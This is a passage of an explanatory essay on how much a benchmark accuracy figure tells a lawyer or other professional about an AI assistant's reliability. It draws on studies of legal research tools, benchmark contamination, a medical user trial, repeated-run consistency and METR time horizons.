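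Bhatt and colleagues admit that showing uncertainty can backfire. If the error bars on a cancer tool's predictions are so wide that many healthy patients fall within the range for early-stage cancer, doctors may start overriding the tool every time. Their review also mostly concerns models that output a category or a number, whereas a contract-review assistant writes prose. The probabilities it uses to pick each word don't give the probability that its reading of a clause is correct, so someone has to produce and test that probability separately.

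### Where the views are compatible

Much of the disagreement disappears once different readers' questions are separated. The partner who buys software for the law firm wants to know which assistant is better, and perhaps whether either is good enough, while the lawyer with the supply agreement wants to know whether to accept a "yes". Mitchell and colleagues list the intended readers of model cards, including developers, policymakers, organisations deciding whether to adopt a model and people affected by one. A professional checking a single output isn't on the list. Bhatt and colleagues call uncertainty a complementary form of transparency and class model cards as information about how a model was developed, so the two positions are compatible.

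*Evaluation Cards* (2026) tries to build this difference into the reporting. It criticises earlier formats for giving every reader the same static document, although readers have different questions about the same evidence. Its system, which draws on 52 papers and 10 interviews, has separate modes for research and non-research readers and covers 101,843 results from 5,816 models. This coverage shows that such a system can work at scale, but not that it helps anyone make better decisions. A non-research mode would still have to serve both the partner and the lawyer.

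The views do conflict over what the lawyer should see while she works. By Mitchell and colleagues' reasoning, she should see the figure with its context, since she will otherwise guess. By Koyejo's, only the partner should have it, because on the lawyer's screen it would look like a certificate. By Bhatt and colleagues', the space should go to information about the clause. In practice, the firm may not be able to keep the figure from her, since the partner might mention that the firm picked this assistant because it scored 90%.

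### Five questions of fact

Which view is right for the lawyer depends on five questions that evidence can help to answer.

1. **Does a benchmark figure carry over to a professional's own work?** Stating the figure makes most sense if its level roughly holds. Choosing a model by its score requires only that the ranking holds. Confidence scores face the same problem, because a developer who checks their calibration on one kind of contract may find that it fails on another.

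2. **What does an average say about a single answer?** If the assistant's errors are scattered unpredictably, the average is close to the best information anyone can give the lawyer. If they cluster in recognisable kinds of clause, the average hides something she could use.

3. **How much does a stated figure change reliance?** If people barely respond to it, stating it does little good and little harm. If they do respond, it matters whether they follow more of the right answers or just more answers. Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020), in *Misplaced Trust*, report that information about a system, including its performance, led people to follow both correct and incorrect recommendations more often, although no group in their experiment saw the performance information alone.

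4. **Do feedback and expertise correct the figure's influence?** A misleading 90% would do less lasting damage if lawyers revised it after seeing a few mistakes, or if their training led them to discount it from the start. Koyejo cites interviews in which practitioners in product and policy work often judged benchmarks inadequate for substantive decisions, which suggests that some professionals are already wary.

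5. **Does other information guide reliance better?** The case for confidence scores, warnings and abstention assumes that people can use them to tell good answers from bad ones. Suresh and colleagues give some reason for doubt, because their participants followed incorrect recommendations even when details of the prediction should have made them suspicious.

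## Whether a benchmark figure carries over to a professional's own work

The vendor's 90% is an average over the questions in its benchmark. It will match the lawyer's experience if she asks the same kinds of question in the same proportions, and if the assistant does as well on each kind as it did in the test. Either condition can fail even if the vendor reported the figure accurately.

### The mix of tasks

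Suppose someone sorts the lawyer's questions into types. If type k makes up a share wₖ of her work, and the assistant answers a fraction aₖ of that type correctly, then

accuracy in use = Σₖ wₖ × aₖ

where the sum runs over all the types. The benchmark score is the same sum with the benchmark's shares in place of hers.

If 80% of a vendor's benchmark questions are routine and 20% are hard, an assistant that gets 97% of the routine ones and 62% of the hard ones right scores 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.62, or 90%. But a lawyer who can read a routine clause herself in a minute uses the assistant mostly for hard questions. If 30% of her questions are routine and 70% are hard, its accuracy for her is 0.3 × 0.97 + 0.7 × 0.62, or 72.5%. She expected 10 wrong answers in 100 and gets 27 or 28, although the assistant performs on each type of question as it did in the test. For a paralegal who asks it only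 routine questions, its accuracy is 97%.

The mix of routine and hard questions can also change which product is better. A rival that gets 92% of routine questions and 72% of hard ones right would score 88% on the benchmark, less than the first assistant, but its 78% on this lawyer's work would be the higher score.

If the vendor published the accuracy for each question type, she could recalculate the score for her own mix of questions, but the result would be less certain than the headline score. Only 100 of the 500 test questions were hard, so the 62% accuracy on them has a 95% interval of roughly 52% to 72%. Her 72.5% depends mainly on that figure, and its interval runs from about 66% to 79%, compared with 87% to 93% for the headline score.

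### Legal research tools

Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, used the task-mix argument in 2024 after Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) reported a high error rate for its AI research tool in *Hallucination-Free?*. The academics were checking what vendors told lawyers. LexisNexis, for example, had promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive had claimed that hallucinations fell "to nearly zero". Both companies use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents in a legal database and a language model writes an answer from them.

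The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions. Eighty were general questions of law, including old bar exam questions, and 70 concerned a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law. Another 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers registered the questions publicly before the test, so they could not later select the ones the tools got wrong. Between March and May 2024 they pasted each question into each product and graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. It counted as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no source for its key points.

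| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

GPT-4 without a legal database hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). The comparison may slightly favor the legal products, because the researchers instructed GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

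Many of the errors would get past a lawyer who checked only that the cited case existed. Westlaw's tool produced a statement that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court on federal law, which no state court can do. When the researchers prompted Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it returned a real case by someone else, with a citation that was "hallucination-free" only in the narrow sense that the link worked.

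LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters both disputed the results. In LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), Jeffrey Pfeifer of LexisNexis complained that the study used a broad definition of hallucination. He said the company's own analysis showed a much lower rate, but he gave no figure. Thomson Reuters objected that the first version of the study had tested the wrong product, Ask Practical Law AI, which searches how-to guides and templates and is not intended for research into cases and statutes. The researchers had used it because the company turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. One critic gave the Westlaw tool a false-premise question that Ask Practical Law AI had failed, and it answered correctly. Thomson Reuters then granted the researchers access. Over all 202 questions, the Westlaw tool was accurate about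 twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated about twice as often.

Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, responded to the Stanford study in a post for Thomson Reuters, writing that internal testing showed accuracy of "approximately 90% based on how our customers use it". He suggested that the study had included question types the company rarely or never sees. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) compared this 90% with the researchers' 42%.

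A different mix of questions could explain some of that gap but probably not most of it. The Westlaw tool answered about 85 of the 202 questions accurately and failed on 117. To reach 90% accuracy, about 108 of those failures would have to be on questions that customers rarely or never ask, because 85 is 90% of about 94 questions. If incomplete answers count as harmless, 67 hallucinated answers remain, and about 52 of them would have to be on questions customers rarely or never ask. Questions with a false premise are the obvious candidates, but accuracy was highest on those.

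Dahn's graders may also have used a more lenient definition of accuracy, or easier questions. He says two lawyers graded each answer and a more senior one settled disagreements, but he doesn't define accuracy or break the results down by type. The academics' grading is somewhat noisy too. A fourth person regraded 48 of the answers without seeing the first grades, and matched them on 85%. The Westlaw tool also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219, which gave it more chances to include a false statement.

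Thomson Reuters also argued that lawyers should not use the tool on its own. In *AI on Trial*, another reply from the company, Colbert wrote that the tool's results should never replace thorough research. A lawyer who checks every source will end up with fewer errors than the tool makes, so a test of the tool alone understates the accuracy of the whole process. But the vendor's 90% doesn't describe the accuracy of that process either.

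These figures describe products from the spring of 2024. LexisNexis released a new version that April, after the test, and Pfeifer expected it to do better. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises readers to treat the study with caution because it seems to cover older versions. That caution is fair, and it applies equally to a 90% figure from 2024. But a lawyer can't tell from the study's age whether the Westlaw tool now hallucinates on 5% of questions or 25%.

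The causes of error may be more useful to her than the totals. In the peer-reviewed version of *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) compared the documents each tool retrieved with the answer it wrote. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% and 61% respectively. If those patterns held, Lexis+ AI's main weakness would matter more to a lawyer looking for the right case, and Westlaw's to one who had the case and wanted a summary. Neither tool's figures would apply to the lawyer with the supply agreement, because the researchers did not test contract review.

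### When the accuracy for each type is wrong

The formula also needs the right accuracy for each type of task. A benchmark figure can overstate this accuracy if the model has already seen the questions. Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, which may include published test questions with their answers. A model that has memorized an answer gets credit for it, but it can't rely on memorized answers for the lawyer's supply agreement, which won't have been in the training data.

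Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, including law and medicine. For 13.8% of them, the search results contained much of the question's wording along with the correct answer. Leaks on that scale can't add much to a high score. If a model scores 90% and gets every leaked question right, its accuracy on the others is 88.4%.

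The true share could be higher, because web search doesn't cover everything a model trained on. Reddy and Karmakar also blanked out either a word of each question or one of the wrong options, asked six models to restore it, and took success as a sign that the model had memorised the question. This flagged an average of 72.5% of the questions. A model that had memorised that many and scored 90% overall might be only 64% accurate on the rest. But the method probably overcounts, since language models learn by predicting missing words and can often guess one from the sentence around it.

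Another way to check for memorization is to write new questions. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025), a critical review of benchmarks, describes a science test on which GPT-4 correctly answered 65% of the published physics questions but only 26% of newly generated ones. Some of that drop may have occurred because the new questions were harder, not because GPT-4 had memorized the published ones.

Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, define the quantity that all these methods are after. If s_B is a model's accuracy on the benchmark's kind of question and s₀ is its accuracy on comparable questions free of leaks, the inflation is

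Δ = s_B − s₀

Nobody can directly observe the score a model would get if it had never seen the test questions, so Song and colleagues look for indirect signs of prior exposure. In their audit, several copies of a model each receive a test question, delete part of it, reword the rest and add irrelevant material. Another copy then answers from the combined notes. Damaging a question should not make it easier, but across 100 questions several models did better with the damaged versions than with a faithful copy. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that clues spread across the notes helped the model recall the original question. The copies may instead have worked out part of the problem while rewriting it, which would help even on a question no model had seen. The audit gives a buyer a reason to doubt some scores more than others, but it does not provide a corrected score.

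Mistakes in the answer key can raise or lower a score. Fodor cites an analysis that found wrong labels on 30% of a Google dataset about emotions, and reports similar problems in MMLU. Suppose the key is wrong for 5% of the yes-or-no questions in the contract benchmark, and an assistant scores 90%. If it answered all of those questions correctly, each answer was marked wrong and its true accuracy was 95%. If it made the same mistakes as the key, its true accuracy was 85%. If its errors were unrelated to the key's, its true accuracy was about 94%. Faulty keys are therefore more likely to lower a good model's score than to raise it, unless the model learned from the same faulty material.

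A benchmark also fixes the wording of each question, while the lawyer will use her own. Reddy and Karmakar had GPT-4o reword 100 MMLU questions, once by paraphrasing them and once by describing key people or things instead of naming them. Two of the six models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B, lost 13 to 15 points under either change. GPT-4o gained 9 points on the paraphrases, possibly because it had written them. Accuracy on the law questions fell from 63.5% to 43.7% when descriptions replaced names, but there were only about 17 of these questions.

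I would not rely on the study's exact numbers. One table gives an average fall of 7.0 points for the indirect wording and another gives 11.5, though both should summarise the same answers. The study also reports 29% accuracy for DeepSeek-R1, a capable model, on four-option questions, which is so close to guessing that a scoring fault seems likely. Older work also suggests that wording affects results. Fodor cites one study in which ChatGPT changed between 20% and 40% of its answers after slight rewording, and another in which the order of the multiple-choice options changed accuracy by up to 25 points.

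Even with sound questions and a sound answer key, a test may not measure the skill it is named for. Fodor's best example is a study in which language models beat human experts at predicting the results of neuroscience experiments from the papers' abstracts. A follow-up found that models trained on neuroscience articles with the letters in reverse order did as well or slightly better, so the models were probably not getting from an abstract what a scientist would. Using the chest drains to identify collapsed lungs was a similar shortcut. If the contract assistant passes its benchmark by noticing the words "prior written consent", it will do fine on standard clauses and badly on one whose consent terms are in a definition 40 pages earlier.

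Fodor concludes that benchmark scores do not reliably indicate a model's general abilities. Most of his evidence comes from models that developers have since replaced, and a lawyer doesn't need general ability from a model she uses for contracts. If the model relies on a shortcut, that does her no harm as long as the shortcut works on her contracts, but she can't tell from the score when it will stop working.

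### The person in between

A benchmark usually gives the model everything it needs to answer. In practice, a person decides what to tell the model and what to do with its reply. The randomised trial in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can be lost at these two steps.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common illnesses and agreed on the right action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked each to work through up to two scenarios, choosing an action and naming the conditions behind the choice. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly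 search engines and trusted health websites. The researchers collected 600 responses per group between August and October 2024, and also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
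| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

Participants with a model were worse at naming relevant conditions than the control group, whose odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of action.

The first loss happened because people left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the relevant information, and participants added more later in only 7 of those. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The second loss came after the model replied. Even when it named a relevant condition, no more than about half of participants put one in their final answer. The models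 suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and participants were not much better than chance at picking the correct ones.

The scoring may exaggerate the fall from about 95% to under 34.5%. A response counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so a model that named several conditions had more chances to match than a participant, who named 1.33 on average. The choice of action doesn't have this problem, because models and participants each picked one option. The models alone averaged 56.3% on that choice, and the fall was much smaller and, for Llama 3, not statistically significant.

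The participants were laypeople and the models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether their users would do better. A doctor would know which symptoms to mention, so less information should be lost that way. But expertise may not stop users from passing over the model's correct answers. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. The lawyer can also leave out information. If she pastes in the assignment clause but forgets the amendment that changed it, the assistant may read the clause correctly and still give her the wrong answer, a problem that didn't arise in the benchmark because it included every relevant page.

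### Ranking models and predicting an error rate

Defenders of benchmarks can accept most of these problems and still argue that scores are informative. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which would be odd if each score reflected only the leaks and quirks of a single test. Newer models also seem to make fewer mistakes on professional questions. LLRX says that models have improved fairly consistently at legal work from one generation to the next. Magesh and colleagues cite earlier research in which general-purpose models hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal queries. In their own test, GPT-4 hallucinated on 43%, although the questions were different.

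Agreement between benchmarks is weaker evidence than it seems, because the tests may share the same faults. Song and colleagues distinguish the ability to do well in exam conditions from the ability to handle unfamiliar problems, and a model that was good only at exams would score well on every benchmark. Improvement on real work is better evidence. But both kinds of evidence mainly help show which model is better, not how often a model will be wrong.

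The evidence is mixed on whether models keep their ranking when a test changes. The ranking held in the remade ImageNet test, but Reddy and Karmakar cite a version of MMLU, rebuilt to keep leaked questions out, that lowered scores and changed the ranking. In their rewording experiment, all six models stayed in the same order with the indirect wording, but GPT-4o moved from fourth to second on the paraphrases. Qwen3-235B's lead over GPT-4o shrank from 24.5 points on the original questions to 9.4 with the indirect wording and 2.1 on the paraphrases. A buyer who chose Qwen for its score would still have chosen the leader, but might have paid extra for a lead that mostly disappeared when the questions were reworded.

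LexisNexis claimed in the full headline of *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* that its legal tool gave accurate answers at more than three times the rate of the Thomson Reuters product. That was true of Ask Practical Law AI, but the ratio was about 1.5 against the Westlaw tool, which does the same job as Lexis+ AI. The comparison depended on the choice of measure as well as the choice of rival. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about equally often overall, but at very different rates once incomplete answers were excluded.

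The most direct evidence from 2026 on whether benchmark scores predict performance with users comes from another part of the medical trial. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams, and compared each model's accuracy on them with participants' success rate when using that model on each scenario. The benchmark score was higher in all 30 comparisons for naming conditions and in 26 of 30 for choosing an action. In several cases, the model scored above 80% while participants using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. Benchmark scores and participants' results were largely uncorrelated, so a high score on a topic did not mean that people would do well on that topic.

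Simulated patients, played by another language model in place of the human participants, chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both better than the real participants. Their results on each scenario only weakly predicted people's choices of action and did not predict which conditions people would name.

This is strong evidence against reading an exam score as a success rate. It is much weaker evidence about whether exam scores rank models by how much they help people, because the 30 comparisons involve only three models. Llama 3 was the best at naming conditions on its own, Command R+ named a condition most often in conversation, and GPT-4o's users named the most in the end, but some of those differences are small enough to be due to chance. A trial with a dozen models of widely different quality might well find that the ones with better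 MedQA scores also helped people more.

A firm that wants to know an assistant's error rate on its own work will therefore have to measure it. If the assistant's true accuracy on that work is about 72.5%, checking 300 answers would give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way. Comparing two assistants can take less work, because both can answer the same questions. If only the first is right on 9% of the questions and only the second is right on 3%, about 125 questions are enough to make the 6-point difference statistically significant. The firm should draw the questions from matters its lawyers brought to the tool, since a sample of convenient old contracts would not match the firm's mix of work, which is also the problem with the vendor's benchmark.

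## What an average says about a single answer

Suppose the firm has measured this and found that the assistant answers 90% of its lawyers' questions correctly. The lawyer with the supply agreement still has to decide about one clause, and her decision should depend on how the other 10% of answers go wrong.

### Three assistants with the same score

Three hypothetical assistants each get 90% of the firm's yes-or-no questions right. The erratic assistant has a 10% chance of error each time someone asks it a question, whatever the question is. The predictable assistant gets every question about an amended contract wrong, which is a tenth of the questions, and gets the rest right. The opaque assistant also always fails on the same tenth of the questions, but they have nothing in common that anyone can recognise.

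If the lawyer has the erratic assistant, she can ask it the same question in three separate sessions and take the majority answer. All three answers are right 72.9% of the time (0.9³), and exactly two are right 24.3% of the time (3 × 0.9² × 0.1), so the majority is right 97.2% of the time. She could do better by checking the 27% of clauses on which the answers differ, because three matching answers are wrong about once in 730 times.

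Asking the same question again doesn't help if the assistant predictably misreads amended contracts, because it will make the error each time. But the user can read the amended contracts herself and accept the assistant's answers on the rest.

| | Accuracy of one answer | Accuracy of a majority of three | Accuracy once the lawyer takes the amended contracts herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 90% | 97.2% | 90% |
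| Predictable | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Opaque | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Neither method helps with the opaque assistant. Asking it again may mislead her, because three identical answers look like confirmation but are still wrong one time in ten. She has to compare its answer with something else, such as her own reading or a model that fails on different clauses.

A test that asks each question once can't tell these assistants apart, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out. They propose running each task several times and calculating

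outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. The erratic assistant would score 0.64, and the other two would score 1. The measure has nothing to do with being right, since a model that failed every task every time would also score 1. To tell the predictable assistant from the opaque one, someone has to look through the errors for a pattern.

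### What happens when researchers ask again

Real models show a mixture of these patterns. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o 198 hard science questions 100 times each, with the randomness setting at its minimum. With the standard prompt, the model was right every time on about 30% of the questions, at least 90 times on about 36%, and more than half the time on about 47%. It was therefore usually, but not always, right on about 17% of the questions.

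The report notes that 30% is not significantly better than the 25% a guesser would score on these four-option questions. This comparison understates the model's performance, because a guesser would score 25% in a single run but would almost never answer the same question correctly 100 times in a row.

Meincke and colleagues also compared a prompt that began "Please answer" with one that began "I order you to answer". GPT-4o's overall results did not differ significantly between them, but the polite version raised the success rate by 61 percentage points on one question and lowered it by 63 on another. These were the most extreme differences among 198 questions, but gaps that large over 100 attempts are not due to chance. A lawyer could therefore learn from a benchmark that wording makes no difference on average, and still get a wrong answer because of how she phrased her question.

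GPT-4o dates from 2024. For newer models, the best evidence comes from agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, gave models ordinary computer tasks and ran each task three times. The last two columns below, calculated from the single-run rates, give the share of tasks an agent would complete in all three runs. The first of these is for an agent with the same chance of success on every task, like the erratic assistant, and the second is for an agent that fails the same tasks every time.

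| Model | Success in one run | Success in all three runs | If failures were random | If failures were fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 34.6% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19.1% | 57.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13.1% | 50.8% |

All three models are closer to the fixed pattern, but their results also show plenty of randomness. In a longer series of ten runs, GPT-5 completed about 36% of the tasks every time and about 78% at least once. It therefore failed about 22% every time and completed the remaining 42% in some runs but not others.

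Majority voting would raise accuracy on some of that 42% and lower it on the rest. If a model has a 30% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right, the majority of three answers is right only 22% of the time.

Some of the inconsistency came from vague instructions. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the tasks to spell out what counted as success, GPT-5's share of tasks completed in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. But they took the extra detail from the scoring program, which a user with a vague request doesn't have. Turning off the randomness in word choice helped two smaller models and hurt a third.

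Consistency also depends on what the user asks for. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) describes a test in which the model DeepSeek answered the same 44 questions about one research paper eight times. On a scale where 1 means identical wording, the answers to factual questions had an average similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.55 for questions that asked for a justification. The test covered only one paper, and similar answers can all be wrong. Still, a lawyer might well see the same difference between asking for a notice period and asking why a clause is enforceable.

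Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Outcome consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Across all their measures, reliability improved only slightly over two years, while accuracy rose. They used one software set-up for each benchmark, so a better-designed product might do better.

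### Whether anyone can recognise the failures

Fixed failures are manageable if the lawyer can predict them. She would naturally expect the assistant to fail on hard clauses and trust it on easy ones. In 2024 Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the language models of the time also made mistakes on tasks that people find easy. The same year, in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested models on pairs of questions, one strictly harder than the other. GPT-4 had the highest consistency score, 92.2%, but even it sometimes solved the harder question and failed the easier one.

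Newer models still make these mistakes, but less often. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) removed faulty questions from older, simpler benchmarks. On most of them, these questions had caused the majority of the apparent errors. Even on the corrected versions, almost every model made some mistakes on almost every benchmark. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tests a simpler task still, keeping to a word limit. GPT-5 managed this 96% of the time, but it succeeded on all ten variants of an instruction only 88% of the time. For the smaller model Qwen3-32B, the figures were 83% and 40%.

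As models get larger, their remaining mistakes on easy questions may also become harder to catch by asking again. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates random error from systematic error in the Qwen3 family of models. On easy questions, the larger models' errors were less random. On the hardest questions, the random share stayed the same or grew, though that trend was noisy. If other models behave the same way, a majority vote will help the lawyer least on easy clauses, which she is also least likely to check.

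A model's own difficulty ratings may be only a limited guide to which questions it will get wrong. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with a graduate economics exam, models rated the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10. The ratings identified the very hardest problems, but below that level they were barely related to how often the models succeeded. Adding an irrelevant detail to a problem lowered accuracy by about 13 points on average, and the drop was largest on problems the models had rated easy.

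Rabanser and colleagues had agents rate their own confidence after each task. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated. On the general research tasks, however, they had not become noticeably better at giving higher ratings to the tasks they got right than to the ones they got wrong, and some of the latest models were worse. These models had improved at estimating their average accuracy, which the lawyer already knows.

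### Which group the clause belongs to

If the failures do follow a pattern, she can replace the overall average with the average for clauses like hers. But her clause belongs to several groups, because it comes from a supply agreement, it concerns assignment, and an amendment has changed the contract. Suppose the assistant is right on 90% of questions about supply agreements, 95% of questions about assignment and 70% of questions about amended contracts. All three figures are correct, and each covers a group that includes her clause. Philosophers and statisticians call the problem of choosing between them the reference class problem. Using a headline accuracy figure means choosing the widest group available, which is every question in the benchmark.

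The narrowest group usually has too few test questions to give a precise estimate. If the benchmark had only ten questions about assignment in amended supply agreements and the assistant got seven right, a 95% interval suited to small samples would run from about 40% to 89%. Accuracy on wider groups doesn't settle how accurate the assistant is on the narrow one. If few assignment clauses have been amended, an assistant could be right on 95% of assignment questions and 70% of questions about amended contracts while getting nearly all the questions about amended assignment clauses right, or nearly all of them wrong.

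### Guarantees for individuals and for groups

Statisticians have proved that this difficulty has no general solution. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The doctor states a range, such as 10 to 15 mmHg, and wants it to contain the true result 95% of the time.

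Split conformal prediction makes it easy to guarantee that about 95% of predicted ranges, across all patients, will contain the true outcome. A statistician fits a prediction formula to half of the past patients, measures its errors on the other half, and makes every range wide enough to have covered about 95% of those errors. The guarantee holds however bad the formula is, provided that new patients come from the same population as the old ones. But it applies only to patients as a whole, so the ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right more than 95% of the time for everyone else.

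A patient wants a 95% chance that applies to someone with her own age, history and symptoms. Barber and colleagues credit Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) with proving that, without further assumptions about the data, a method can guarantee this for every individual only if the ranges it gives are infinitely wide on average. If the records are detailed enough, no past patient matches the new one exactly, so the past patients put no limit on how she might respond unless the doctor assumes that similar patients respond similarly.

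Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee, 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. They proved that no method can do much better than the crude one of aiming for 99.5% coverage overall. This works because, even if all of the 0.5% of errors fell in a single tenth of the population, they would affect only 5% of that tenth.

Suppose the firm wants its contract-review assistant to be at least 90% accurate in every possible tenth of its work. By the same arithmetic, the assistant needs to be at least 99% accurate overall. If more than 1% of its answers were wrong, someone could pick a tenth of the work that contained enough of the errors to bring its accuracy below 90%.

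These results are about predicted ranges for a quantity, but *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites similar results for the average outcome given a person's features. If the outcome is whether an answer is right or wrong, that average is the case-level reliability the lawyer wants.

Two options remain. One is to name the groups in advance and test enough cases in each. Barber and colleagues do this with a method that works even when the groups overlap, because it uses the widest range required by any sufficiently large group the patient belongs to. Similarly, the lawyer could go by the lowest accuracy among the groups her clause belongs to, which is 70% in the example above. This would let the firm promise her a level of accuracy for amended contracts as a group, but not for the particular contract she is working on.

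The other option is to assume that similar cases have similar results, so predictions for individuals improve as data accumulates. That assumption may be reasonable for blood pressure, but it is much less safe for a language model whose success rate on one question moved by over 60 points when the prompt changed from a request to an order.

### From one answer to a whole contract

The lawyer usually needs several answers. If the assistant is right on 90% of questions and its errors are independent, it will get all ten questions in a contract right only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). To get nine contracts in ten entirely right, it would need to be 99% accurate on each question.

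The 35% figure assumes that errors are independent. If the assistant got every question wrong in one contract out of ten and none wrong in the others, 90% of contracts would be error-free. If it made exactly one error in each contract, no contract would be error-free. The average number of errors per contract is the same in all three cases.

Mistakes can also cause further mistakes within a single answer, because a language model builds on what it has already written. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared smaller models with a stronger one as they wrote. The bigger of these models performed better at the start of an answer but declined more as it went on. One common warning sign, variation in meaning between repeated answers, appeared about 30% less often in a confident but error-prone state that contained nearly four times as many fabrications. The largest model compared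 had 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models, so the size of the effect may be different for the lawyer's assistant.

The evaluation organisation METR measures how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines task length as the time a human expert needs, and a model's 50% time horizon as the length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. At the 80% horizon, it is expected to succeed four times in five. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.

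Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in early 2026, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, a second-hand report, puts the 80% horizon at a little over three hours. Someone who heard only the 16-hour figure might give the model two days' work and expect it to be finished, when the odds are about even. If the horizons were exactly 16 and 3 hours, the same kind of curve would put the 90% horizon at just over one hour and the 99% horizon at under four minutes.

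Those last two figures show how quickly the horizon shrinks, but they are not reliable estimates. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises with length roughly as METR assumes. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

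Critics also doubt that the horizons apply to ordinary work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic, and quotes METR's acknowledgement that all of them can be scored automatically and none involve working with other agents. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its real internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

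Even a perfectly measured horizon is an average over tasks of the same length. A 50% success rate on 16-hour tasks could mean that the model has an even chance of completing each one, or that it always completes half of them and never completes the rest.

### Alarms and all-clears

Accuracy also combines two kinds of error that have different consequences. Suppose the firm uses a tool to flag dangerous clauses, and only 2% of the clauses are dangerous. The tool flags 95% of the dangerous clauses and clears 95% of the safe ones, so its accuracy would be 95% whatever the share of dangerous clauses.

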